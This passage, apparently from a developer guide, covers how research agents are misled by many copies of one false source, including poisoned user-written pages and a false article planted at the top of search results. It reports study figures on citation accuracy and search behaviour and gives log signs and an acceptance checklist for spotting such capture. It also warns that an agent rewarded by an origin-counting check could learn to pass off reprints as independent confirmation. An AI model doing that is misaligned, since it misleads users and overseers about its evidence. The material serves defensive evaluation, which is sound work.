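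Every document for a task in the study supported the same false conclusion, and the researchers didn't vary how many origins the documents had, so the results can't show whether an agent distinguishes copies from separate reports. The researchers also didn't plant documents supporting true conclusions, so the defences may have worked partly by making the agents doubt everything. A developer who adopts the defences should measure how many true claims the agent then rejects.

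### What a citation audit can and can't show

Many developers already check whether an agent's citations support its claims. Onweller and colleagues used such a check to see what happens when an agent searches more. They let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches, and counted how many citations led to a page that supported the stated facts.

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
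|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell by about 42% on average. The figure is in percentage points, from 79% to 37%, so the models lost more than half of their original accuracy. Meanwhile, at least 92% of links still worked and at least 92% of the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models had too much material to combine, but they didn't test that explanation.

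The audit suggests that extra searching can make an agent's citations worse, so an agent that searches again whenever its verdict is uncertain should reread the cited passages before it answers. A developer who compares two versions of an agent should also give both the same number of tool calls, because a difference in searching could hide the effect of the weighting.

The audit didn't examine clusters, however. It didn't record where the pages got their information, so we can't tell whether copying caused the fall. It also didn't check whether the claims were true, so an agent could score 100% by accurately citing reprints of a false story.

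Zhao and colleagues first check whether an important claim has a relevant citation, then whether at least two cited sources support it, and then whether those sources have at least two origins. Later steps examine how the answer handles disagreement. Of the 256 answers from Tencent's assistant, 23 failed the first step, 4 failed the second and 85 failed the third. A check that only counted supporting sources would have passed all 85.

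Developers shouldn't reward an agent for passing this test. Some true claims have only one origin, and an honest answer about them can't pass the third step, so the agent could learn to present reprints as separate confirmation. A fairer score would compare the number of origins the agent reports with the number that exist.

### Signs of capture in an agent's logs

A developer can't know the right answer to most questions users ask, but may still be able to tell from the agent's logs that a cluster has misled it. The clearest sign is that the agent's confidence rises after it opens a page that adds no new origin. The developer can see this only if the agent records its probability for each important claim after every page it reads.

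A search that ends early is another sign. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an agent called Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question. When the collection contained eight copies of a claim, it averaged about 1.9, because it stopped once it found a page that gave an answer. Copies of true claims shortened the search as much as copies of false ones, so a short search shows only that the agent had less chance to find contrary evidence.

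The developer should also check whether the agent opened an origin. Yang and colleagues examined this in three agents. The agents reached the passage with the real answer in 53% to 72% of runs when the collection held one false copy, but in only 20% to 31% when it held eight. Among questions they had previously answered correctly, they followed the eight copies 25% to 34% of the time if they had found that passage and 70% to 85% of the time if they hadn't. The copies misled these agents more by keeping them from finding the evidence than by outweighing it once they had found it.

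When sources conflict, a careful agent should search more. Shah and Ozgur placed one false article at the top of the first search results, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Its average number of tool calls only rose from 6.45 to 6.61, and its stated confidence stayed high. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, but the same comparison is easy to make with a newer one.

Comparing an agent's logs across many questions can show that it depends on a few sources, which a single log would not show. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents often rely on the same few user-written pages across many related questions. A developer can list the pages that appear most often for each topic and trace their claims first.

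Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. An easy question needs few searches, and a good reference page may be worth citing in many answers. The signs are most useful for choosing which answers a person should trace by hand.

### An acceptance checklist

The exact limits depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, but the developer should set them before running the test. An agent is ready to use if it meets all of these conditions on claims that played no part in its tuning:

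1. Adding copies of one origin barely changes its probability for a claim, say by no more than five percentage points, whether the claim is true or false.
2. Adding separate origins moves its probability close to the exact value, even if the pages use similar words or cite one another.
3. With the weighting, it accepts fewer false claims, and the share of true claims lost stays below the limit.
4. Its probabilities are calibrated, and the weighting improves its Brier score by at least the chosen margin.
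5. It says that a question is undecided when the deciding evidence is missing.
6. It reports the right number of origins on each side, or a range that includes it.
7. It still meets the other conditions after any change to its model, prompt or search tool.
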